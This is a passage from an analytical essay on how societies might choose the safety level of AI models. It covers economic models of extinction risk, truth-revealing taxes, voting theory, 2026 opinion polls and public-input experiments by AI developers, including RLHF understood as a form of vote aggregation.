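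How long that takes depends on the curvature of utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. At a curvature of 1 (log utility), each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, without limit. At a curvature of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a ceiling.

With log utility, consumption has to grow about 55-fold before $v$ reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a curvature of 2, a 57% rise in consumption is enough, so society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% total risk of extinction. The answer is just as sensitive to the yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when $v$ reaches 5. Since $v$ is already 6, society should never start, even with log utility.

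The one-in-three result also depends on the assumption, in this version, that nobody gets richer without AI. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds growth from other sources and finds a weaker case for accepting high risks.

In a fuller version, Jones assumes that the economy would grow at 2% a year without AI and that the whole risk of extinction comes at the moment society adopts AI. He calculates the highest risk worth taking. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner ask the same question about a "benevolent social planner", an imaginary ruler who maximises human well-being. The results below assume that their planner discounts the future at 3% a year.

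| Highest one-off extinction risk worth taking | Curvature of about 1 | Curvature of 1.5 | Curvature of 2 | Curvature of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones: AI raises growth to 10% | 35% | – | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Jones: AI makes consumption infinite | 93% | – | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Jones: AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate | 57% | – | 29% | 26.5% |
| Growiec and Prettner: AI raises growth to 30% | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% | – |

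In the table, a modest change in curvature can turn a gamble worth taking into one clearly not worth taking. If well-being has a ceiling, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk. Longer lives can justify more risk because they add years of well-being rather than consumption within each year. If AI could halve the death rate, a society with a curvature of 2 or 3 would accept about a one-in-four chance of extinction.

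At a curvature of 2, the two papers' answers differ by a factor of several thousand because people start at very different distances from the ceiling on well-being. Jones sets the ceiling so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, which puts the average American at six-sevenths of the highest possible well-being. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption against a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a curvature of 2, people would then be within one part in 47,000 of the ceiling and have almost nothing to gain from AI. Faster growth cannot explain the difference between the papers, since it should make Growiec and Prettner's planner more willing to take risks.

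The same assumption makes a year of life worth roughly 47,000 years of consumption. That is far above the estimates from the wage studies, so Jones's numbers seem the better guide at this curvature. The planner's 45% at a curvature of 1 is based on a much more ordinary value of about eleven years of consumption.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

In a 2025 paper, Jones takes the development of AI as given and asks how much a society should spend to make it safer. In the main case, there is a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. With a curvature of 2, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output each year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of output to limit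 deaths from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

The recommended share falls to 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of it. There is also a point below which the model recommends spending nothing, which Jones approximates as

$$\xi \times T \times W < 1.$$

Here $\xi$ is the fraction of the removable risk that a year's output would eliminate, $T$ is the number of years available, and $W$ is what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of output. In the main case, their product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above the cutoff. If the risk of extinction is 0.1% instead of 1%, the product drops to 0.3, and by this reasoning the right amount to spend is zero.

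Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The recommended spending averaged 8.1% of output a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. Jones makes a fairly strong case for spending more than the world does now, because even with the lower range of risk, the recommended amount was at least 1% of output in 65% of runs. His case for any particular figure is weak, and he told Gilson (2026) in an interview that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

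Growiec and Prettner get much larger amounts. With log utility, 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, consumption would return to its original level about seven years after an eightfold cut, so the result is less absurd than it sounds. But this willingness to pay depends heavily on an economic boom that may never happen.

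None of these results depends on giving great weight to future generations. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending against catastrophes. They think this is a better basis for democratic policy than longtermism, which gives great weight to people in the distant future and could justify extreme sacrifices today.

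### Assumed preferences and real ones

Neither Jones nor Growiec and Prettner collected people's preferences. They chose a formula for well-being, took its curvature from earlier research or tried several values, and worked out what someone with those preferences should accept. Jones also used the $10 million value of life, which comes from small, everyday risks. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their formula uses one number both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity would bear. They call using it for extinction risk "uncharted territory".

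A model with a single representative person also leaves out the differences between people that a public decision has to deal with. Jones points out that poor people would accept a larger gamble than rich people, because extra consumption means more to them, and that cautious people would accept a smaller one. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads may end up deciding for everyone, and that these leaders seem, from their public conduct, to mind the risk less than most people do.

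The models are still useful for working out what follows from a given attitude to risk. To find out people's attitudes, a government would need to ask them, and they might not answer truthfully.

### Why people misstate their values

People are again tempted to free-ride when a government asks them how much they value safety. Suppose each of the five groups has to pay for the second step in proportion to the value it reports. D could report 0 and get the step free, because the others' values add up to 22 and the step costs 20. But if E also reports 0, the total falls to 6 and nobody gets the step.

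Now suppose the groups split the cost equally, whatever they report. The third step is worth 17 in total, which is less than it costs, so it should not go ahead. But E values it at 9 and would pay only 4 towards it. If E reports 13, the total rises to 21 and the step passes. So people have a reason to exaggerate when a higher answer doesn't raise their bill. Most surveys give them this reason, since respondents rarely expect to pay the amount they state.

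### A tax that rewards honesty

The economists Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found a remedy in the early 1970s. Each group reports how much it would gain or lose at each level after paying its share of the cost, and the government picks the level with the highest total. A group pays a tax only if its report changed the outcome, and the tax equals the others' total loss from that change.

| Group | Net value at level 1 | At level 2 | At level 3 | Best total for the others without this group | Others' total at level 2 | Tax |
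|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −5 | −9 | 40 (level 3) | 39 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −4 | 35 (level 2 or 3) | 35 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | −1 | 33 (level 2) | 33 | 0 |
| D | 8 | 13 | 14 | 21 (level 2) | 21 | 0 |
| E | 14 | 26 | 31 | 9 (level 1) | 8 | 1 |
| **All groups** | **23** | **34** | **31** | | | **2** |

Level 2 wins with a total of 34, and it is also the level given by Samuelson's condition. Without A, the other four would have chosen level 3, which is worth 40 to them. They get 39 at level 2, so A pays 1. Without E, the others would have chosen level 1, which is worth 9 to them. They get 8 at level 2, so E also pays 1. B, C and D pay nothing because level 2 would have been among the best choices without any one of them.

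E would like level 3 and could get it by exaggerating, but it would end up worse off. If E is honest, it gets a net value of 26 and pays a tax of 1, which leaves 25. If it exaggerated to get level 3, it would gain 31 but owe a tax of 9, because the others' combined value would fall from 9 to 0. That would leave E with 22. A would also do worse by keeping quiet, because it would avoid the tax but lose 9 at level 3, compared with a total loss of 6, including the tax, if it is honest.

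Honesty works for any set of values. If $v_i(k)$ is what level $k$ is worth to group $i$, the group ends up with

$$v_i(k) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(k) - \max_{m} \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(m).$$

The last term depends only on what the others report, so the group can't influence it. The first two terms add up to the total for everyone, so the group does best when the government picks the level that maximises this total. The government will pick that level if the group reports its own value honestly. The group doesn't need to know or guess what the others will report.

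Groups can easily defeat the procedure by working together. Suppose D and E each add 100 to their reported value for level 3. Level 3 then wins, and would still win if either of them dropped out, so neither has changed the outcome alone and neither owes tax. D ends up with 14 instead of 13, and E with 31 instead of 25. A, B and C together lose 14. Secret ballots would make such a deal harder to enforce, but people who share a strong view about AI might all exaggerate without a deal.

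The tax also raises money, and returning it to the groups can reward lying. If the government shared the 2 it collects equally among the groups, each would receive 0.4. B could then report a loss of 3 at level 2 instead of 1. Level 2 would still win, but taxes on the others would rise to 7 in total and B's share to 1.4. The money therefore has to go to someone outside the procedure. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that no procedure can always choose the best level, make honesty everyone's best strategy and balance its budget. Wasting 2 would be acceptable for a gain of 34, but the share lost could be larger in other cases.

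High stakes are a more serious problem for AI. The tax discourages exaggeration only if people can pay it. If E had only 3 to pay with, it could claim that level 3 was worth a million, pay its 3 and end up with 28, more than it would get by being honest. Someone who expects AI to kill their family might sincerely report an unlimited value for safety, and a patient who expects it to find a cure might report an unlimited value for speed. Adding up the reports can't show which of two unlimited values is greater. The procedure also assumes that a unit of money matters equally to a person whatever else happens to them, which is reasonable for a small fee but not when their life or savings are at risk.

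### Whose money counts

Even honest answers depend on what people can afford. Someone on a low income may value her life as much as anyone but offer only $20 for a reduction in risk that a richer person would pay $100 for. The value of a statistical life also depends on income, and the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* tells analysts to adjust the figure as real incomes change.

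Economists can correct for this with distributional weights, which count each unit of money gained or lost by poorer people for more. Suppose D and E are three times as rich as A, B and C, so that a unit of money matters three times as much to the poorer groups. Counting the poorer groups' gains and losses three times gives totals of 25 for level 1, 24 for level 2 and 3 for level 3, so level 1 now narrowly wins. The weights favour less safety here because the poorer groups want less of it but pay an equal share of the cost. If D and E paid a larger share, the result could reverse.

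One might instead assign the same value to everyone's life, however little they could pay. This treats lives equally, but it can make poor people pay for more safety than they want. The Regulatory Review's *New Recommendations for Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions* notes that the public often pays for regulation through higher prices, and that measuring people's values is meant to show whether they gain more from the lower risk than they lose. Someone has to choose between these approaches, and measuring willingness to pay can't determine which is fair.

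### What surveys of value can measure

In surveys, the amount people say they would pay often barely changes with the size of the benefit. In an experiment from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. When surveys ask about risks to life, this pattern makes the resulting value of a life almost arbitrary. Paying $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of death implies that a life is worth $10 million, but paying the same amount to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk implies that it is worth $1 million.

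Careful survey design can help. Phaedra Corso, James Hammitt and John Graham found in 2001 that what people said they would pay tracked the size of a risk much better when they saw the risk as coloured dots among thousands of others. But that study was about road accidents, which respondents have some experience of. It is less clear that dots would help people tell a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.1% chance. That difference matters because, under Jones's model, the first would justify heavy spending and the second would justify none.

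The result also depends on whether a survey asks what people would pay for more safety or how much compensation they would want for doing without it. John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies in 2002 and found that people asked for about seven times as much, on average, as they would pay. A far smaller gap would change the result in the running example, where the third step costs 20. If the groups wanted 18% more than the 17 they would pay for that step as compensation for giving it up, level 3 would win.

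Part of this gap is reasonable, because people's wealth limits what they can pay but not what they can ask for. Which amount to use depends on who is entitled to what. If developers are entitled to release risky models, the public should be asked what it would pay to stop them. If people are entitled not to be put at risk by strangers, developers should have to ask how much compensation the public would accept. Few people would accept any sum for a large chance of death, so asking about compensation could let one person block a dangerous model. Economists can measure both amounts, but deciding who holds the entitlement is a matter for law and politics.

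### Buyers and citizens

The American philosopher Mark Sagoff objects to asking what people would pay when the question is political. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he described asking his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a Californian wilderness. Many said they would enjoy visiting the resort, and few had any interest in hiking there if it stayed wild. But the students overwhelmingly opposed the plan because they thought it was wrong. They would have paid as consumers to visit a resort that they opposed as citizens.

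An AI user could easily be divided in the same way, willing to pay extra for a model that never refuses a request but convinced that no company should sell one. Sagoff complains, much as Elster does, that surveys of willingness to pay treat a belief like this as one more taste. We would not decide whether a defendant is guilty by asking how much each juror would pay for a conviction, because we want to know whether the jurors' reasons are good.

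Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, criticised such surveys in the 1990s for treating a contribution to a shared cause like the purchase of a private good. The amount a person is willing to give may sensibly depend on whether others will give too, but the survey question usually leaves that out. A respondent might also refuse to pay anything for safer AI because she thinks the company that created the risk should pay. Survey researchers call this a protest answer and often drop it from the average, although it expresses a clear view about who should pay.

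Defenders of valuation reply that people can include their moral beliefs in the amount they offer. They can, but the amount then depends on their income as well as the strength of their belief, and it doesn't show whether the belief is well founded. A better reply is that citizens can't avoid trade-offs by refusing to name a price. If they reject the hospital safeguard because it costs $4 billion a year and saves 300 lives, they have decided that saving a life in this way is not worth $13 million. They would probably decide better if they knew that and knew what people pay to avoid similar risks elsewhere. Sagoff objects to letting the sum determine the decision, but his objection leaves citizens free to use the figures as evidence.

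## Counting votes and survey answers

A ballot avoids some of the problems with willingness to pay, because a poor voter's ballot counts as much as a rich voter's and nobody has to put a price on a life. But an ordinary ballot doesn't record how much each voter stands to gain or lose. And when people disagree about several things at once, a majority vote may not produce a stable answer.

### The voter in the middle

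The safety levels in the running example form a scale from 0 to 3. Since every step costs each group 4, A is best off at level 0, B and C at level 1, and D and E at level 3. Each group likes levels less the further they are from its best level on either side. Economists call such preferences single-peaked.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with single-peaked preferences, the median voter's best level can't lose a majority vote against any other level. When the five groups are ordered by their best levels (0, 1, 1, 3, 3), the middle group wants level 1. It forms a majority with the groups below it against any higher level, and with the groups above it against any lower level. So level 1 beats level 0 by four groups to one, and beats levels 2 and 3 by three to two.

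This result holds only if the groups can choose any level. If a developer offered only levels 0 and 3, groups A, B and C would vote for level 0, although four of the five groups prefer level 1 to level 0.

It also requires preferences to have a single peak, and some reasonable people's preferences don't. Someone might think that moderate safeguards annoy honest users while stopping only incompetent criminals. She would like level 3 best but would prefer no safeguards to moderate ones. With enough voters like her, there may be no level that beats all the others.

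### Rules that nobody can game

Taking the median also gives people no reason to lie. E wants level 3, but the median would stay at level 1 whatever E claimed. D and E could change the result by lying together, but only if both claimed to want level 0, which would move the result further from what they want. So they can't gain by working together, although they could defeat the Clarke–Groves tax that way.

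The average is much easier to manipulate. The groups' best levels average 1.6, which rounds to 2. If C claimed to want level 0, the average would drop to 1.4 and round to 1, which is what C really wants.

In 1980 the French economist Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules share the median's advantage. He considered rules that ask each voter only for a best level, treat all voters alike and never pick a level that everyone would happily swap for another. The ones that always make honesty the best policy add some fixed ballots to the real ones and take the median of them all. With $n$ voters whose best levels are $p_1, \ldots, p_n$, the designer chooses $n-1$ fixed ballots $q_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}$, and the rule picks

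$$\text{median}(p_1, \ldots, p_n, q_1, \ldots, q_{n-1}).$$

Five groups need four fixed ballots, and different choices give very different rules.

| Fixed ballots | Level chosen in the example | What the rule amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1 | An ordinary majority decides |
| 0, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Going below a level takes the agreement of four groups out of five |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | The most cautious group decides |
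| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | The least cautious group decides |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | Level 2 stands unless every group wants more or every group wants less |

Society could therefore build caution into the vote without giving anyone a reason to lie. But the last rule reaches the efficient level only because its designer wrote 2 on all the fixed ballots. Choosing those ballots gives the designer a good deal of power over the result, and the designer would have to learn from somewhere other than the vote that 2 was the right number.

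### Strong and weak preferences

Majority voting stops short of the efficient level because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel. When the vote stops at level 1 instead of level 2, A, B and C gain 6 between them, while D and E lose 17.

When groups share the cost equally, a majority approves a step if the median group values it at more than its share, which is 4. The median values of the three steps are 6, 3 and 2, so only the first passes. Under Samuelson's condition, a step passes if the mean value is more than 4. The means are 8.6, 6.2 and 3.4, so the first two pass. The results differ for the second step because a minority values it far more than the other groups do.

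A vote can also set the safety level too high. If three groups slightly preferred a strict filter on chemistry questions and the other two groups were chemists who needed the answers for their work, the majority would impose the filter even if the chemists lost much more than the others gained.

Quadratic voting, which the American economist Glen Weyl has done most to promote, tries to bring intensity back in. People can buy as many votes as they like, but $v$ votes cost $v^2$, so one vote costs 1, two cost 4 and ten cost 100. If votes had a constant price, someone who thought the first one worth buying would keep buying. With a rising price, they stop when the next vote costs more than it is worth to them. Suppose a voter would gain $u$ from level 2 and thinks that each vote raises its chance of winning by $p$. She does best by maximising $puv - v^2$, which means buying

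$$v = \frac{pu}{2}.$$

If everyone has the same $p$, people buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. In a contest between levels 1 and 2, D and E would then cast 17 votes for every 6 from A, B and C, so the efficient level would win.

This result rests on some fragile assumptions. One person pays 100 for ten votes, while ten people who agree to buy one each pay 10 in total, so people can gain by organising or inventing fake voters. The true $p$ in a national vote is close to zero, so people who vote at all probably do so for other reasons, and their votes may not reflect how much they have at stake. Rich people can also buy more votes.

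Some versions deal with that last problem by giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend. Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used tokens in 2019 to rank bills that needed funding. Tokens only work when a ballot has several questions, because people show how much one question matters to them by giving up influence on the others. If the safety level were the only question, everybody would spend all their tokens on it, so each group would have equal weight and level 1 would again win three to two.

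Quadratic voting also gives more influence to people who feel strongly, even when that is because they have badly overestimated or underestimated the danger.

### When safety is more than one thing

Black's result requires the options to be ordered on a single scale, but release policies differ in several ways at once. For example, three policies could all keep misuse equally low but differ in other ways.

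| Policy | Misuse | Privacy | Delay | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan: release now and monitor every conversation | Low | Poor | None | Everyone |
| Delay: test for another year, then release without monitoring | Low | Good | One year | Everyone |
| Restrict: release now, without monitoring, to licensed organisations | Low | Good | None | Few |

A shopkeeper who wants to use the model would hate to be shut out, dislikes waiting and doesn't mind monitoring, so she ranks the policies Scan, Delay, Restrict. A journalist objects most to monitoring and can easily wait, so he ranks them Delay, Restrict, Scan. A hospital doctor needs the model soon and works for an organisation that would get a licence, but she worries about her patients' records, so she ranks them Restrict, Scan, Delay.

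The shopkeeper and the doctor prefer Scan to Delay. The shopkeeper and the journalist prefer Delay to Restrict. The journalist and the doctor prefer Restrict to Scan. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so they don't give the group a consistent ranking.

Whoever runs the votes can then choose the winner by setting their order. If the first vote is between Scan and Delay, Scan wins and then loses to Restrict. If the first vote is between Delay and Restrict, Delay wins and then loses to Scan. The policy left out of the first vote always wins, so a company that organised the votes could get any of the three results even if it counted the votes honestly.

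Voting on each measure separately might be worse. If each of the three voters said yes only to their favourite, every measure would fail two to one, and the model would be released with no protection against misuse, an outcome none of them wanted.

More complicated counting rules can break a cycle, but different rules break it in different places. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters that fits the three policies here.

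| Voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Scan | Scan | Delay | Restrict | Restrict |
| Second choice | Delay | Restrict | Restrict | Scan | Delay |
| Third choice | Restrict | Delay | Scan | Delay | Scan |

Three respectable voting methods each produce a different winner from the same ballots. The Borda count gives a policy two points for each first place and one for each second place, and Restrict wins with 25 points to Delay's 24 and Scan's 20. Instant runoff eliminates Restrict, which has the fewest first places, and Scan then beats Delay by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs ignores the narrowest majority in the cycle, Scan's 12 to 11 over Delay, so Delay wins.

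The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no better counting rule would remove the problem. Suppose we want a rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one ranking for society. The rule should work whatever rankings people hold, and its result should be consistent, so that if it ranks Scan above Delay and Delay above Restrict, it also ranks Scan above Restrict. If everyone prefers one option to another, the rule should rank that option higher. Its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Arrow showed that the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, in which one person's ranking always prevails.

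Conitzer and colleagues explain that people who design voting rules usually give up the condition that the ranking of two options should depend only on how voters rank those two. In the example, the Borda count violates this condition. It ranks Restrict above Delay, although 13 of the 23 voters prefer Delay, and removing Scan would reverse the order. One can also avoid Arrow's conclusion by assuming that people hold only certain kinds of preferences, as Black did, or by measuring how strong their preferences are, which brings back the difficulties of willingness to pay. Some political theorists hope that deliberation would make cycles rarer by getting people to agree on what the dispute is about.

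Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that if any of three or more options can win and people may rank them in any order, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes rewards a dishonest vote. Moulin's rules avoid this only because he assumed that the options lie on a single scale. A society that wants to vote on safety therefore has a reason to settle questions such as privacy and access first, so that the vote is only about the level of risk. But that gives a lot of influence to whoever settles those questions.

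### What the polls of 2026 found

No country has held a vote on the safety level of AI models, so opinion polls are the nearest thing to a count of what the public wants. In American polls this year, large majorities have favoured caution. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of adults released on 30 September, 86% supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports the network's poll of 1,002 registered voters, conducted on 15–18 May. Asked to choose what regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation.

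In an October poll by Reuters and Ipsos, majorities of both Democrats (80%) and Republicans (61%) wanted stricter government regulation of AI, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

Pollsters also often ask whether AI is moving too fast, but their wording varies. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) is about how fast Americans are adopting AI. The Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked how fast AI is developing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Quinnipiac asked what American AI companies should do.

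| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January, 1,005 registered voters | Speed of the use of AI | About 60% too fast, 30% about right, 6% too slow |
| AP-NORC, published in October, US adults (Los Angeles Times) | Speed of AI's development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University, published 30 September, US adults | What AI companies should do about powerful systems | 30% stop until someone can evaluate their safety, 47% slow down, 14% keep the current pace, 5% speed up |

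Quinnipiac's figures for keeping the pace and speeding up come from Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In September, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll in which only half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Sampling error of about three points can't explain a gap between 50% and 64%, so the wording, the timing or the choice of respondents must matter. Still, very few people in any of these polls want AI to go faster.

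### What a poll answer leaves out

Politicians can learn from these polls which direction most people want to go, but not how far. Quinnipiac's respondents accepted slower development without hearing whether the delay would be a month or ten years, and supported "independent safety standards" without hearing how strict those would be. If a pollster asked the five groups whether they wanted some safeguards even if those had some drawbacks, B, C, D and E would all say yes. That is 80%, close to Quinnipiac's 86%, and it is compatible with levels 1, 2 and 3.

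Polls also tend to ask about one goal at a time. Elbalad News reports that 81% of respondents in Quinnipiac's survey said safety should come before staying ahead in innovation, and 69% said it was important to keep competing with China, so at least half the sample gave both answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, similarly found that most people wanted AI development to slow down and that most also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China does.

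These people aren't necessarily confused. They may hope that China will slow down too, or they may value the lead but be willing to give up part of it. A regulator would need to know how much of it they would give up.

Some pollsters state a trade-off. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) describes a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters on 3–7 April. A majority preferred stricter regulation even when the question warned that America might lose its lead as a result. This is better evidence than answers to a question about safety alone. But "falling behind" could mean a few weeks or a permanent military disadvantage, and people who pictured different things gave the same answer.

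People will also answer questions about options they know nothing about. Around 1980, the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues asked people in Cincinnati for their views on the Public Affairs Act of 1975. About a third gave one, although no such act existed. AI policy is full of options that most people have never had reason to think about. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours caution, reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10–11 June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. A respondent can easily want one, but would have to know a good deal about computer security to judge whether anyone could guarantee it and what would have to be given up for it.

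Answers about policy also depend on beliefs about the technology. Gallup found that 56% of people who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible trusted it at least somewhat, compared with 30% of those who wanted to keep safety rules. The two groups may disagree more about how much risk there is than about how much they would accept. Pollsters can partly separate the two questions by telling respondents to assume a fact. Quinnipiac University (2026) did this in March by asking who should read medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both the AI and a human, and only 3% would rely on the AI alone. Regulators would learn more from similar questions about release policy ("suppose experts agreed that the risk was one in a thousand") than from another question about speed, though people find such small probabilities hard to judge.

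Polls are more useful for finding out which harms people want a safety level to cover. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own. Open-ended questions can reveal concerns the pollster didn't think of. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), 1,087 adults answered questions aloud in March and April. The firm's criticism that multiple-choice questions oversimplify people's views is fair, though the firm has an interest in promoting its own method.

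### Platforms that let the public write the options

In 2023, two AI companies tried a more open kind of vote, in which members of the public could propose options as well as choose between them. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran one with OpenAI and describes it in *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). Over two weeks in June, 1,000 Americans, chosen to match the census on age, sex, income and region, completed a sentence about what it would take to make AI safe for the public. An online tool showed them two endings at a time, and they chose the one they preferred. They could also write their own. The organisers supplied 92 of the 136 endings, and participants wrote the other 44, including the five that ranked highest.

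Each ending got a score based on how often it won. The highest-scoring ending, at 67, was that people should fully understand AI models and not rely too much on what they don't understand. Sufficient regulation came next with 66, and a call to drop regulation and "let it run wild" finished last. Statements about oversight, public understanding and governance generally scored higher than those about particular dangers, among which misuse ranked highest.

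A ranking like this can help a developer decide what to test for, as the organisers intended, but it is little help in deciding how much risk is acceptable. The fourth-placed ending was that AI should "help (not hurt) people", and nobody had to choose between slightly more help and slightly less hurt. The organisers also removed statements they thought no one could act on, including one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. That made sense for designing tests, but in a vote on safety levels it would have excluded the most cautious option.

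OpenAI had promised to consider the findings and respond. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, joined a discussion with six participants and agreed that overreliance needed better evaluation. In its written response, OpenAI mostly listed work it was already doing and did not commit to changing any model.

Anthropic went further later that year with Collective Constitutional AI, a project it ran with the same organisation. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans what principles a chatbot should follow. The participants answered on Polis, an online platform where people agree or disagree with short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast about 38,000 votes.

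Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike, and Anthropic favoured statements with support in every group. It scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. With two groups of equal size, a statement accepted by 90% of one group and 40% of the other scores 0.36, while one accepted by 62% of each scores 0.38. The second ranks higher, although fewer people agree with it overall. This method protects minorities better than a simple majority would, but it also favours statements too mild for anyone to object to.

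Anthropic turned the result into a constitution, trained a small model on it, and compared this model with one trained on a constitution its own staff had written. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias. So a developer can train a model on principles the public has chosen without making it noticeably worse. But principles such as "avoid harm" don't specify how much harm is too much. Anthropic also still decided who took part, which statements to merge and when to stop.

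The public's constitution remained a research exercise. In 2024 Anthropic added one principle from it, about respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The constitution it published in January 2026 was mainly the work of its own staff. OpenAI paid ten teams to experiment with public input. In 2025 it compared the views of about 1,000 people around the world with its rules for model behaviour and changed some of the rules.

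Anthropic has since put more effort into interviews than votes. In December 2025 an AI interviewer talked to about 81,000 Claude users around the world about what they hoped for and feared from AI. Interviews let people explain themselves, which a ballot does not, and no human team could have held so many. But all the participants used Claude and had volunteered. The sample therefore excluded people whom AI affects without their using it, such as a pensioner who has never opened a chatbot but loses her savings to an AI-assisted scam. No rule connected the answers to a decision either, so Anthropic could interpret and use them as it liked.

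### The vote hidden in model training

Developers also aggregate preferences when they train their models, usually without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Conitzer and colleagues called the leading companies' primary method in 2024, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to build a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score, and then trains the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. In the most common version, the scores $r$ have to fit the formula

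$$P(\text{a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

The formula assumes that each answer has one true score and that raters disagree because of random errors. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a cautious reply to a question about toxins and 30% prefer a fuller one. The cautious reply then scores 0.85 higher, and unless the developer limits the training, the chatbot will learn to give the cautious reply nearly every time. The 30% might be chemists with a strong reason to want the fuller reply, but the reward model can't take that into account.

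Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that, with three or more answers, this kind of training effectively ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count. If the 23 voters had been rating three answers instead of three policies, the developer would have ended up with the answer in Restrict's place, even though a majority preferred the one in Delay's. Nobody at the company would have chosen the Borda count or considered other voting rules.

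Developers have often recruited raters through Mechanical Turk, Upwork and similar marketplaces for paid online work, and no one would have chosen these raters as an electorate on purpose. Conitzer and colleagues think developers should first ask who the model affects, and then find people who can represent them. They suggest choosing representatives the way citizens' assemblies choose members, or letting people vote for representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. They also want developers to choose the counting rule openly, after studying what it does when people disagree.

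One of their ideas is that a model could reflect a divided public by varying its answers or by listing several views in one reply. This suits private settings much better than public protection. It seems sensible for a question about abortion. But if 70% of people wanted the model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, a model that refused 70% of the time would be nearly useless as a safeguard, because someone who asked ten times would have a 97% chance of getting help at least once.

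Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, object that fine-tuning is only one of the stages at which somebody makes a choice for everyone else. Developers also decide what data to collect, how to label it, what kind of model to build and what to train it for, and a training objective can already contain a trade-off between accuracy, safety and cost. The earliest choice, whether to build and deploy a system for a given use, is the closest to setting a safety level. Even careful vote-counting among raters cannot reopen that choice once the company has made it.

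Bachmann and colleagues offer a mathematical framework for judging how well a system responds to people's preferences at each stage, but deliberately do not design institutions. They concede that the framework needs outside input, because most of the people a model affects are not experts in machine learning and will usually need some deliberation, or an organisation that can speak for them, before they have preferences worth counting. Someone also has to decide whose preferences should weigh more at each stage, and Bachmann and colleagues would let the public decide that too, perhaps through a deliberative council with expert advisers.

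## How deliberation changes what people want

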